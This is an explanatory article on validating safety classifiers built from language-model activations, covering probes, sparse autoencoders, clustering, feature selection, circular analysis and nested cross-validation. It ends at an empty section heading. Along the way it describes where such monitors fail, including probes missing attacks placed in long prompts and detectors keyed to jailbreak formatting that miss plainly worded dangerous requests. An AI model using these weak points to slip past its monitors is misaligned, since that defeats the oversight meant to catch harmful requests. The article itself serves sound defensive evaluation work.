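# Validating safety classifiers built by clustering and feature selection on model activations

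## How a safety classifier is built from model activations

A safety classifier is a program that sorts the inputs or outputs of an AI system into safe and unsafe. For large language models, a common choice is a second language model that classifies the conversation, but this can double the cost of every request. A cheaper kind of classifier uses the first model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The model already computes these, so the added cost is small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built such classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the classifiers that Google has since deployed in Gemini, its language model.

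The simplest version is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations with labelled examples. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) takes the 4,096 numbers that the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B computes at the last token of a prompt, and trains a six-layer network on them to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Other researchers add more steps. They group activations into clusters, select the features that seem to matter, combine them into a risk score, and go back and change something if the score performs poorly. The pipeline is the whole sequence from raw activations to final decision, including every such choice. Because each choice uses data, a score tuned on one dataset can look accurate there, and its clusters and features can look real, even when none of these results would replicate on other data. Researchers in genomics and brain imaging made the same errors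 earlier, and much of the remedy comes from them and from statistics.

### Recording and encoding activations

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers per token and outputs another, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and the researcher has to decide which to keep. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, keep the last prompt token's activation at every layer, because it summarises the preceding text and feeds directly into the model's next word. Kramár and colleagues keep every token's activation at one layer from the middle of the model.

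The choice of token can change what the classifier detects. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations slightly later, after the formatting that follows the instruction. At the earlier position, the activations cluster mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while at the later one they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Two researchers who differed only in this choice could therefore build detectors for different things. Their scores would still be similar on a dataset where the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others.

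Single entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own, because models pack more concepts into the list than it has entries. Many pipelines therefore insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. One such unit is a latent. With *h* for the activation and *z* for the list of latents, the SAE computes

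$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, and the function σ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder approximately reconstructs the original activation from the few latents that remain. Training makes the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction small while keeping *z* sparse, either by penalising the size of the latents or by keeping only the largest few. Typically, 4,096 numbers go in, 16,384 latents come out, and about 100 of these are active on any one input, according to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), which presents a clustering detector from ETH Zürich. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing, but the training objective does not require this and contains no safety labels.

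### Clustering, and naming the clusters

Clustering groups examples that are close together, without using labels. The standard method, k-means, takes the number of clusters, *k*, as an input. It starts with *k* cluster centres, called centroids, often chosen at random. It assigns every example to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its examples, and repeats both steps until no example changes cluster.

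Take six examples with one number each: 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 14. Let *k* be 2 and start the centroids at 1 and 2. In the first round only the example at 1 belongs to the first centroid, and the other five pull the second centroid up to their mean, 7.6. Now 2 and 3 are closer to the first centroid, so they switch. The centroids move to 2 and 11, and nothing changes after that. With activations the arithmetic is the same in thousands of dimensions. The quantity that k-means drives down is the total squared distance between examples and their centroids,

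$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_c} \lVert z(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

where μ_c is the centroid of cluster C_c. Each round lowers this sum or leaves it alone, but the procedure can get stuck at a mediocre grouping, so a different random start may give different clusters.

Whoever builds the classifier also has to choose *k*, the number of clusters. A popular guide is the silhouette score, which compares each example's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tries every *k* from 4 to 12 on harmful prompts and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. It then retrains its encoder to pull members of the same cluster together, clusters again, and repeats the process several times. The harmful clusters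 moved further apart, but the separation between harmful and benign prompts, which is what a detector needs, got worse on both benchmarks.

Clustering methods vary. One recursive form of k-means, run on activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started with 64 clusters and repeatedly split each in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 included clusters of verbs, place names and drug codes, which were coherent but had no particular bearing on safety. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as noise, without needing the number of clusters to be set in advance. Researchers have run it on the decoder weights of SAEs, where it groups latents instead of prompts. For Gemma-2-2B, it discarded more than 90% of the latents as noise.

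To use a cluster for safety classification, we need to label it, usually with the share of its prompts that are unsafe. If 40 of the 50 prompts in a cluster are labeled "unsafe", the share is 80%, and a new prompt that falls in that cluster looks suspicious. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) breaks model outputs down this way because a good average can hide a few very unsafe clusters. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to embeddings, which are numerical summaries of whole question-and-answer pairs. A person judges a few representative pairs from each cluster, and if the unsafe share among them passes a threshold, the whole cluster counts as unsafe. A classifier is then trained on the pairs, each labeled according to its cluster.

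Panebianco and colleagues evaluate their clusters by purity, the share of examples that belong to the majority class of their cluster. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, purity reached 0.97. But about 92% of those conversations are safe, so a single cluster containing all of them would score 0.92. Putting each conversation in its own cluster would always score 1. They acknowledge both weaknesses and also report a precision of 79% (the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe) and a recall of 75% (the share of unsafe conversations that were flagged).

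A language model can also name the clusters. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) runs k-means on one part of the data, then uses GPT-5.4 to write a name and a one-sentence description for each of 64 clusters from examples in another part. A fluent name is weak evidence that a cluster is a real group, because a capable model can write one for almost any set of texts.

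### Selecting features and setting a threshold

Many pipelines select individual latents as well as clusters, or instead of them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, give a clear example. Their system watches a model's output as it appears and cuts it off when it turns unsafe. They start from conversations labelled safe or unsafe as wholes. For each conversation they record the highest value that each latent reaches on any token, and then they give latent *j* the score

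$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{unsafe} - \mu_{safe}}{\sigma_{unsafe} + \sigma_{safe}}$$

where μ is the mean of those values in each class and σ their standard deviation, a measure of spread. A latent that averages 3 on unsafe conversations and 1 on safe ones, with a spread of 2 in both, gets (3 − 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The same difference in means with half the spread gets 1. Fang and colleagues keep the top latents, typically 32. While the model writes, they multiply each selected latent's current value by its *s* and add up the results. When the sum passes a threshold, generation stops.

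They also tried other ways to rank the latents, including correlation with the label, and report very similar rankings. The choice of layer mattered far more. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, by roughly 20 points. They compared the layers on three of the datasets used for their headline results, so anyone who chooses layer 18 because of this comparison is using the same datasets to select the layer and to evaluate the classifier.

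Upadhyaya and Sikdar rank latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about whether a response is labeled harmful. Mutual information doesn't show whether the latent is higher for harmful or harmless responses, so they add a plus sign if its average is higher for harmful responses and a minus sign if it is lower. They keep the top five latents of each sign in each layer. Three language models label the responses by voting on whether each one is harmful, and they agree with human annotators about 94% of the time.

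Software agents can now search for features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that takes a request such as "find safety-relevant features", clusters a set of prompts, and tests every feature for a difference between groups. The system drops features whose difference is too small or too uncertain, and a language model then screens the rest and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. A second agent writes hypotheses about what a feature responds to, tests them and rewrites them. This search is efficient, but one request can set off thousands of comparisons that no person looks at.

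The last setting is the threshold that turns a score into a decision. A lower threshold catches more unsafe inputs but raises the false-positive rate, the share of safe inputs that the classifier flags. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which closely resemble attacks, count less than either of these errors. Different weights would give the same probe a different threshold and different error rates.

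### How many choices there are

An SAE with 16,384 latents at each of 32 layers gives 524,288 candidate features, and the classifier's builder must still choose a cluster count, a token position and a threshold. Upadhyaya and Sikdar work with 688,128 latents over the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 1,048,576 over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

The possible combinations of settings also multiply. A researcher willing to consider 32 layers, three ways of combining tokens, nine cluster counts and four ranking formulas has 3,456 possible pipelines. Each can also vary in its threshold, the number of latents it keeps and its random seed, which sets the random starting point of training. A researcher who tries only a dozen pipelines, but would have tried others had the results been worse, is still choosing from the larger set based on results. Kramár and colleagues train each probe design from 100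 seeds and keep the best, and they also use AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to generate new designs.

### Splitting data and testing for chance

The basic protection is to divide the data into three sets. The researcher fits the classifier on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between settings, and uses the test set only once, after every choice is final, to estimate performance. *Safety Beyond the Interface* splits roughly 100,000 prompts into about 80,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. For example, a researcher can divide 1,000 prompts into five parts of 200, train on four parts and score the classifier on the fifth, repeat until each part has been held out once, and average the five results. Panebianco and colleagues use cross-validation in place of a validation set to choose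 among four types of classifier.

Choosing a classifier and measuring its performance require separate data. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind picked the seed with the lowest validation error, and found that another seed was frequently much better on the test set. Reporting that other seed would have introduced selection optimism, the amount by which a classifier scores better on the data used to choose it than on fresh data. They made a small exception when comparing probes combined with language models. There, they varied the thresholds and took the results directly from the test data, arguing that varying a single parameter does no harm.

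A common measure of performance is the AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three unsafe prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the unsafe prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate of a classifier in use.

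An AUROC of 0.89 on six prompts could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that scores and labels are unrelated. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the labels played no part in building the score, shuffling them is a direct way to compute the p-value. With the six scores fixed, there are 20 equally likely ways to assign the three "unsafe" labels at random. Two of them give an AUROC of 0.89 or more, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. Real datasets have far too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw a thousand or so at random.

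A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. For example, a latent that responds to cooking might happen to be more active on the unsafe prompts in one sample, with p = 0.03. A researcher who accepts every latent with p below 0.05 would add it to the risk score. At that cut-off, a valid test wrongly selects about one in twenty of the latents that are unrelated to safety.

### Four claims

Papers on activation-based classifiers tend to make several claims at once, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for the rest.

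The most modest claim is that the score predicts whether new examples of the same kind are safe or unsafe. It may not do so for examples of a different kind. One of the linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

A different claim is that the clusters are real groups that exist independently of the algorithm. K-means cannot establish this by itself, because it always returns the number of clusters it was given. This limitation is known from older work on poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a network to respond to a hidden trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looked for the planted examples by splitting activations in two with k-means. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible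 Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data contain any poison. A classifier also doesn't need real groups to predict well. Cutting a smooth continuum into arbitrary slices can still be useful if one end is more dangerous.

Another claim is that each selected feature is associated with the label, so its difference between safe and unsafe examples would persist in a new sample. A classifier can predict well even if this is false for some of its features. For example, a score built from 32 latents can work well because ten of them are associated with the label, while the other 22 were selected by chance. A researcher who interprets all 32 would then be explaining noise in those 22.

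The strongest claim is that the score tracks the intended property. The classifier may instead detect a confound, which is another property that correlates with the label in the data, such as topic or prompt format. If every unsafe prompt in a dataset comes from a collection of jailbreaks and every safe one from ordinary chat, a classifier that detects odd formatting will pass both a held-out test and a label-shuffling test. The latents it uses will have a real, repeatable association with the label, but the classifier will still miss a dangerous request written in plain English.

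## Why choosing and scoring features on the same data misleads

A latent that separates safe from unsafe prompts in one dataset does so partly because of a real difference and partly by chance. Picking the best of thousands of latents favours those that chance helped, so measuring their performance on the same prompts inflates their scores. Using the same data to choose a hypothesis, cluster or feature and then to evaluate it is called circular analysis, or double dipping.

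According to *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), using data twice is harmless if the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. Researchers meet this condition when they choose a brain region from an anatomical map and then analyse its activity, but not when they choose a region because it responded more to one picture than another and then report how much more it responded.

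Selecting groups of examples can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a hypothetical study in which researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. When they split the neurons by their activity beforehand, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first measurement happened to be low, and a second measurement would usually be higher even without the manipulation. The same can happen with a language model's refusal rate when it is estimated from a few answers per prompt. The prompts with the lowest rates will tend to seem improved after any change to the model, even one that has no effect on refusals.

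### Overfitting, leaked data and confounds

A classifier overfits when its fitted numbers, such as a probe's weights, reflect noise in the training data. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 prompts, whatever their labels, so perfect training accuracy on that many prompts isn't evidence that the probe will work on new ones. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard feature selection as a cruder form of weighting, in which every feature gets a weight of 1 or 0, so selection can overfit too.

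Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no paper in their field that had tested a linear classifier on its own training data. But of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, they found that 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, meaning one that used the same data for selection and scoring. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The distortion in the 57 papers may have been small or may not have affected the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that those papers were wrong.

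Circular analysis is different from leaked test data, where copies or close paraphrases of test prompts end up in the training set. Deleting the duplicates fixes a leak. Circular analysis can occur even if every prompt is unique and the classifier never trains on a test prompt, because the test labels influenced which features the classifier receives.

Testing on fresh data from the same sources can expose selection optimism but not a confound. A latent selected by luck will do no better than chance on the new sample, while one that responds to the odd formatting of jailbreaks will work as well as before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between estimation error and measuring something other than what the claim is about. It illustrates both with a copy of BERT, an early language model, that has random weights. Some of the model's activations on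 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, but correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. A probe also beat chance in cross-validation. That doesn't show that the model computes sentiment, because information about sentiment can pass from the input words through a random network.

### An example with nothing to find

Suppose we have 200 prompts, half of them unsafe, and 16,384 features whose values are random numbers. We compute each feature's correlation with the label, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 or −1 if the relationship is perfect. A correlation of about 0.14 in either direction is enough to pass a test at p < 0.05, and about 5% of the features, or 819, will pass. The largest correlation will be about 0.3.

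A simple risk score adds up the 32 features with the largest correlations, after flipping the sign of those that are lower on unsafe prompts. This score has an AUROC of about 0.97 on the same 200 prompts but 0.5 on new prompts. The difference of 0.47 is selection optimism, and it arises without fitting any weights except the signs. Each chosen feature separates the two classes by about half a standard deviation. Adding 32 of them multiplies the separation by 32 but the noise by only about 5.7 (the square root of 32), so the classes end up 2.7 standard deviations apart.

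We can estimate the largest correlation for any number of features. If a feature is unrelated to the label, its correlation *r* over *n* prompts has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. Multiplying *r* by √*n* therefore gives a number *z* that approximately follows the standard normal distribution. The chance that *z* is further than *t* from zero is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among *m* features we expect at most $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$ to be that far out. Setting this to one gives

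$$t = \sqrt{2\ln m}, \qquad |r|_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 16,384 features and 200 prompts, the formula gives 0.31. This is slightly too high, since the typical maximum is 0.29.

Because of the logarithm, adding features raises the largest chance correlation only slowly. Searching all 32 layers instead of one increases the number of features to 524,288, but the largest chance correlation only rises from 0.31 to 0.36. Collecting more prompts has a much larger effect. With 20,000 prompts, the one-layer figure falls from 0.31 to 0.03. Real latents overlap in what they respond to, which usually makes the maximum smaller. The bound still applies because it doesn't assume that features are independent.

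Real latents are also zero on most prompts, which creates a different kind of coincidence. If a latent is active on just five of the 200 prompts, there is a 3% chance that all five are unsafe. Among 1,000 such latents, about 30 will be active only on unsafe prompts. Someone who reads the five prompts for one of these latents may well find a theme in them.

### The same error in genomics and brain imaging

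Around 2000, cancer researchers had similarly shaped data, with measurements of thousands of genes in each of a few dozen tissue samples. They often picked the most promising genes using all the samples, then cross-validated a classifier on those genes alone. Stanford's course notes page *K-fold cross-validation* presents this as the wrong method. In its example, a researcher has measurements of 1,000 genes for 200 people and keeps the 20 most significant genes before starting cross-validation.

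The course's textbook simulates the error with 50 samples and 5,000 random features. It keeps the 100 features that correlate best with the labels, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour. The average error over 50 simulations was 3%, although no classifier can have a true error rate below 50% on such data. In a group of ten samples set aside after the selection, the chosen features still had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels. Repeating the selection for each fold, without the held-out samples, reduced that correlation to about zero.

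Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured the effect on real tissue data in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. One dataset covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal), and the other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples of two types of leukaemia. Other researchers had reported error rates at or near zero on these data using only two or three genes.

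Ambroise and McLachlan split each dataset roughly in half 50 times. Each time, they trained a linear classifier on one half, dropped the genes with the smallest weights, and repeated this until few genes were left. They used the other half only for the final test. For the colon data, the lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. The bias was only about 5 percentage points for the leukaemia data, where the types are easier to tell apart. With another method, which adds genes one at a time, cross-validation after selection gave an error of 6.5% for three genes on the colon data, compared with about 15% when the selection was repeated inside cross-validation.

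They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that any relationship between the labels and the genes was due to chance. Cross-validation after selecting the genes still gave an error near zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection inside cross-validation, the error was 40–45%, about what guessing achieves when the classes are unequal.

When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted the colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated bias almost disappeared. They found this unsurprising, because almost any choice of genes works once the hard cases are gone. A small gap between the two kinds of cross-validation may therefore only mean that the data are easy, which matters for anyone who cleans a safety dataset by removing ambiguous prompts. Some years after their warning, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* still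 found the bias in a fairly large number of publications.

In brain imaging, the error can occur even when researchers train and test a classifier on separate data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select locations in the brain that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then divided the data, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. A classifier could tell both the type of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results when they replaced the scan data with random numbers.

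Selecting the locations without the test data reduced accuracy to chance, both on random numbers and for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still significantly better than chance. The circular analysis had made a real effect and a spurious one look equally strong.

A stricter selection criterion does not solve this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected locations where A exceeded D, correcting properly for the number of tests, and then compared A with B there. The comparison was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would give about five. The correction had kept out most false regions, but locations at the edge of the true region were still more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity in condition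 A. Similarly, controlling the false discovery rate limits how many useless latents enter a classifier, but on the data used to select them, the chosen latents will still look better than they are.

### Repeated rounds

Most researchers select features, refit the classifier, look at the errors, change something and select again. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of 200 prompts right, and a researcher tests eight variants of it on the same prompts. Each variant changes the verdict on ten prompts and is as likely to fix an error as to introduce one, so none is really better. On average, the best of the eight will still get about 4.5 more prompts right by luck, a gain of a little over two percentage points. If the researcher starts from the winner each time and gains as much in every round, the measured accuracy reaches about 91% after five rounds, while the true accuracy is still 80%.

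The researcher has tried 40 variants in total. Trying all 40 on the original classifier and keeping the best would have inflated the score by only about 3.4 points. Working in rounds inflates it by 11, because each round keeps the lucky changes from the one before and adds new ones. The inflation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in a single comparison it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of variants.

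Looking at individual errors can make this worse. A researcher who reads ten missed prompts and adds a latent that is active on all ten will almost certainly improve the score on those prompts, whether or not the latent helps with others. Researchers also find it hard to reconstruct afterwards what they did. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Software agents can repeat this cycle much faster.

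A separate validation set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder bias in studies that build several gene sets from training samples alone, then use the validation samples to pick the best one. The winning set's validation score is still too high, but less so, because it is the best of a few candidates instead of thousands. Choosing between algorithms also introduces bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares ten standard classification methods and describes the effect of reporting only the best result as drastic. A trustworthy estimate requires either data that wasn't used in any round of selection or nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each fold.

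### Borderline cases

Many pipelines begin by dropping latents that are rarely active. This isn't circular if the researcher counts activity over all prompts together, without using the labels. Shuffling the labels would leave the same latents in place, so the filter can't select latents for matching the labels by chance. The filter also helps, because rare latents are the most likely to be active only on unsafe prompts by coincidence. Leaving test prompts out of the count is still cleaner, since future prompts won't affect which latents are kept.

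Some filters use the labels in a less obvious way. Suppose there are 900 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones. The researcher measures how often each latent is active in each class, averages the two rates, and keeps the latents with a high average. The unsafe rate is noisier because it comes from fewer prompts, so the filter favours latents that were active on unsafe prompts by chance. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn of the same bias when one experimental condition has more data than another. Adjusting the filter's cut-off until the AUROC looks good also uses the labels, because the AUROC is calculated from them.

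When a researcher clusters prompts without labels and then keeps the cluster with the largest share of unsafe prompts, only the second step is circular. Suppose 1,000 prompts, half of them unsafe, are split into 20 clusters of 50 that have nothing to do with safety. The most unsafe cluster will typically be about 63% unsafe. With 50 clusters of 20, it will be about 75% unsafe, because small clusters vary more. The researcher can keep the cluster but has to measure its unsafe share again on new prompts. Testing whether the clusters differ in their activations is also circular, because the algorithm drew the boundaries to make them differ, so that test needs special methods.

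Choosing a layer because it did best in a published plot is fine if the plot and the new evaluation use different data. With public benchmarks they often use the same data, so a researcher who has never compared layers can still report a score inflated by someone else's selection. The inflation is usually small, because a model has few layers and neighbouring ones behave alike. For a classifier with about 90% accuracy on 1,000 test prompts, picking the best of 32 layers adds at most about 2.5 percentage points on average. Fang and colleagues gained about 20 points by changing layers, far more than luck would explain on a test set of that size. Their choice of layer is probably right, even if their reported score is slightly too high.

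## Held-out testing of the whole pipeline

Cross-validation measures how well a procedure turns labelled prompts into a classifier. With five folds, the researcher runs the procedure five times and discards the five resulting classifiers. The classifier for actual use comes from one more run on all the data, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains for medical tests. The estimate applies to this final classifier only if the first five runs include everything the last run does, so every step that uses data has to run again in each fold, on that fold's training prompts alone.

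Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, divide the work in each fold into three steps. The researcher first learns all transformations from the training prompts, then trains the classifier on the transformed training prompts, and finally applies the same transformations, unchanged, to the held-out prompts and scores the predictions. For a classifier built on activations, this means the following:

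| Step | Learn from the training prompts | Do with the held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation of each feature | Subtract that mean, divide by that deviation |
| SAE | Encoder and decoder weights | Encode the activations |
| Clustering | Number of clusters and their centroids | Assign each prompt to the nearest centroid |
| Cluster naming | Names, and each cluster's unsafe share | Look up the cluster's name and share |
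| Feature selection | List of latents, with signs and weights | Read only those latents |
| Layer choice | The layer that does best on part of the training prompts | Read activations at that layer |
| Threshold | The cut-off that gives the desired false-positive rate | Compare each score with the cut-off |

Training an SAE five times takes a lot of compute, but it is often unnecessary. Many researchers download an SAE that someone else trained on general text. Its training didn't use the safety prompts, so it can stay the same in every fold. An SAE that the researcher trains or fine-tunes on the safety prompts has to be refitted in each fold, like any other fitted step.

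If cluster names influence the score, the examples used to name the clusters have to come from the training prompts, because a researcher who reads 64 cluster names and keeps the clusters that sound dangerous is selecting features. In five-fold cross-validation, this work has to be done afresh in each fold. A language model with fixed instructions can do that, but a person will remember the first fold's clusters when they get to the second. If a person has to do it, a single split into training, validation and test sets works better than cross-validation.

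The threshold should be set using scores from prompts that the classifier didn't train on. An overfitted classifier gives safe training prompts lower scores than new safe prompts, so a threshold that flags 1% of the safe training prompts will flag more than 1% of new ones.

### Steps that don't use labels

Scaling, SAE training and clustering can all run without labels, so there is a reasonable argument for doing them once, on all the data. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook that simulates early feature selection on random data, makes an exception for such steps and allows them before cross-validation. For example, a researcher may keep the 1,000 most variable features across all samples, because a filter that ignores the labels gives no feature an unfair advantage.

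This is correct when features and labels are unrelated, because then no label-free step can produce accuracy above chance. But Moscovich and Rosset show that the estimate can still be wrong when they are related, because the held-out examples influenced the transformation and future examples won't have.

Their main simulation uses the textbook's kind of filter, keeping the eight most variable of 100 or 1,000 features, and then fits a linear regression. They measure variability across training and held-out examples together. The held-out error was too high in every configuration they plotted. A single extreme value can make a feature variable enough to pass the filter. If that value belongs to a held-out example, it magnifies any error in the feature's coefficient when the model predicts that example. In one configuration, with 20 to 25 training examples, the held-out error would have led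 a researcher to reject the fitted model in favor of always predicting zero, although the fitted model did better on new data.

The bias can also go the other way, making the held-out error too low. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with its own average outcome, and we have 20 training examples and one held-out example. We predict zero for any category that appears fewer than twice among all 21 examples. The held-out example counts towards its own category, so it needs only one match in the training data to avoid the zero prediction, while a new example needs two matches among the 21. With noise-free outcomes, Moscovich and Rosset's formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36 for the held-out example and 0.72 for a new one, where always predicting zero would give 1. Dropping rarely active latents works the same way, since each held-out prompt helps to keep the latents it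 activates.

Clustering has a similar effect. Each prompt pulls its cluster's centroid towards itself, so in a cluster of five, a prompt's distance to the centroid is 20% less than its distance to the mean of the other four. If a detector flags prompts that are far from every safe cluster, safe held-out prompts that were included in the clustering will be closer to the centroids than new safe prompts would be, and the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

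In the realistic examples that Moscovich and Rosset analyse, the bias disappears as the number of examples *n* grows with the number of features *p* fixed. If *n* is fixed and *p* grows instead, the bias in a simplified version of the variance filter approaches *p*/*n*, which grows without limit. But the variance of the outcome in that model is *p*, so the bias is only about 1/*n* of that variance. They also cite a study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which running principal component analysis (which compresses many features into a few combinations) on all the data made cross-validation too optimistic, while another common preprocessing method made little difference.

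Scaling constants computed from 50,000 prompts will barely change if a fifth of the prompts are left out, so computing them on the whole dataset before cross-validation is mostly harmless. An SAE or a fine-grained clustering fitted to a few hundred prompts can change much more, so fitting it on the whole dataset is riskier. Preprocessing before splitting is common. Moscovich and Rosset looked at 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validation and found seven in which the whole dataset was preprocessed first.

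### Nested cross-validation

A researcher who refits every step correctly can still get an inflated score by comparing several settings and reporting the best one. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this on random data with 40 samples, 6,000 features and no difference between the two classes. They tuned a support vector machine and a classifier that assigns each sample to the nearest class mean, choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. For the support vector machine, they selected three features afresh in each fold, so only the tuning could cause a bias. The estimated error averaged 41.7% for the support vector machine and 37.8% for the other classifier, but the true error was 50% for both. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

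The reason is that each setting's estimate is partly luck. Suppose *K* settings all have the same true error *E*, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one is below *E* is

$$\Pr(\min(e_1, \dots, e_K) < E) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K$$

which is already 99.9% for ten settings. The remedy is to treat the search for the best setting as one more step of the procedure, and to repeat it in each fold. This is nested cross-validation:

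1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into three inner folds.
3. For each candidate setting, run the whole pipeline on two inner folds and score it on the third. Do this three times, so that each inner fold is held out once, and average the scores.
4. Take the setting with the best average and run the pipeline with it on all the prompts outside the outer fold.
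5. Score the resulting classifier on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

The researcher then runs steps 2 to 4 on all the prompts to build the classifier that will be used. These steps may well have selected different layers or different numbers of latents in the five outer folds. The average is still valid because it describes the whole procedure, including how its selections vary with the data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who described it in 1974.

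On the random data, Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% for the nearest-mean classifier, slightly above the true 50%. Leaving out one sample puts its own class in the minority, 19 against 20, which tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer. This is a more likely cause than the one they gave, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because a smaller sample can't raise the error when there is nothing to learn. Larger folds with equal class shares avoid the imbalance. In similar simulations, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nested cross-validation gave chance-level results at every sample size.

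Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested the same shortcut on 13 real and artificial benchmarks. They tuned two settings of a classifier either once on all the data or separately within each fold. Tuning on all the data made the error look lower on every benchmark, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. This bias was far smaller than on Varma and Simon's random data, but often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

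They also found that searching over settings can make the classifier itself worse. On samples of 64 artificial examples, they adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error started to rise after 30 to 40 steps. Nested cross-validation includes this increase in its error estimate.

Fixing the layer that most folds chose and then cross-validating again with that layer can overestimate performance. Cawley and Talbot examined a similar shortcut, which takes the median of the settings tuned on five samples. Its performance estimates were too optimistic even when no test example had been used in the tuning, because a median over five samples is a better choice than anyone with a single sample could make.

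Nested cross-validation takes more computation. Ten settings require 5 × (10 × 3 + 1) = 155 runs of the pipeline, and 3,456 settings require 51,845. This is feasible for linear probes on stored activations, but not if every run trains an SAE.

### A nested check on language-model activations

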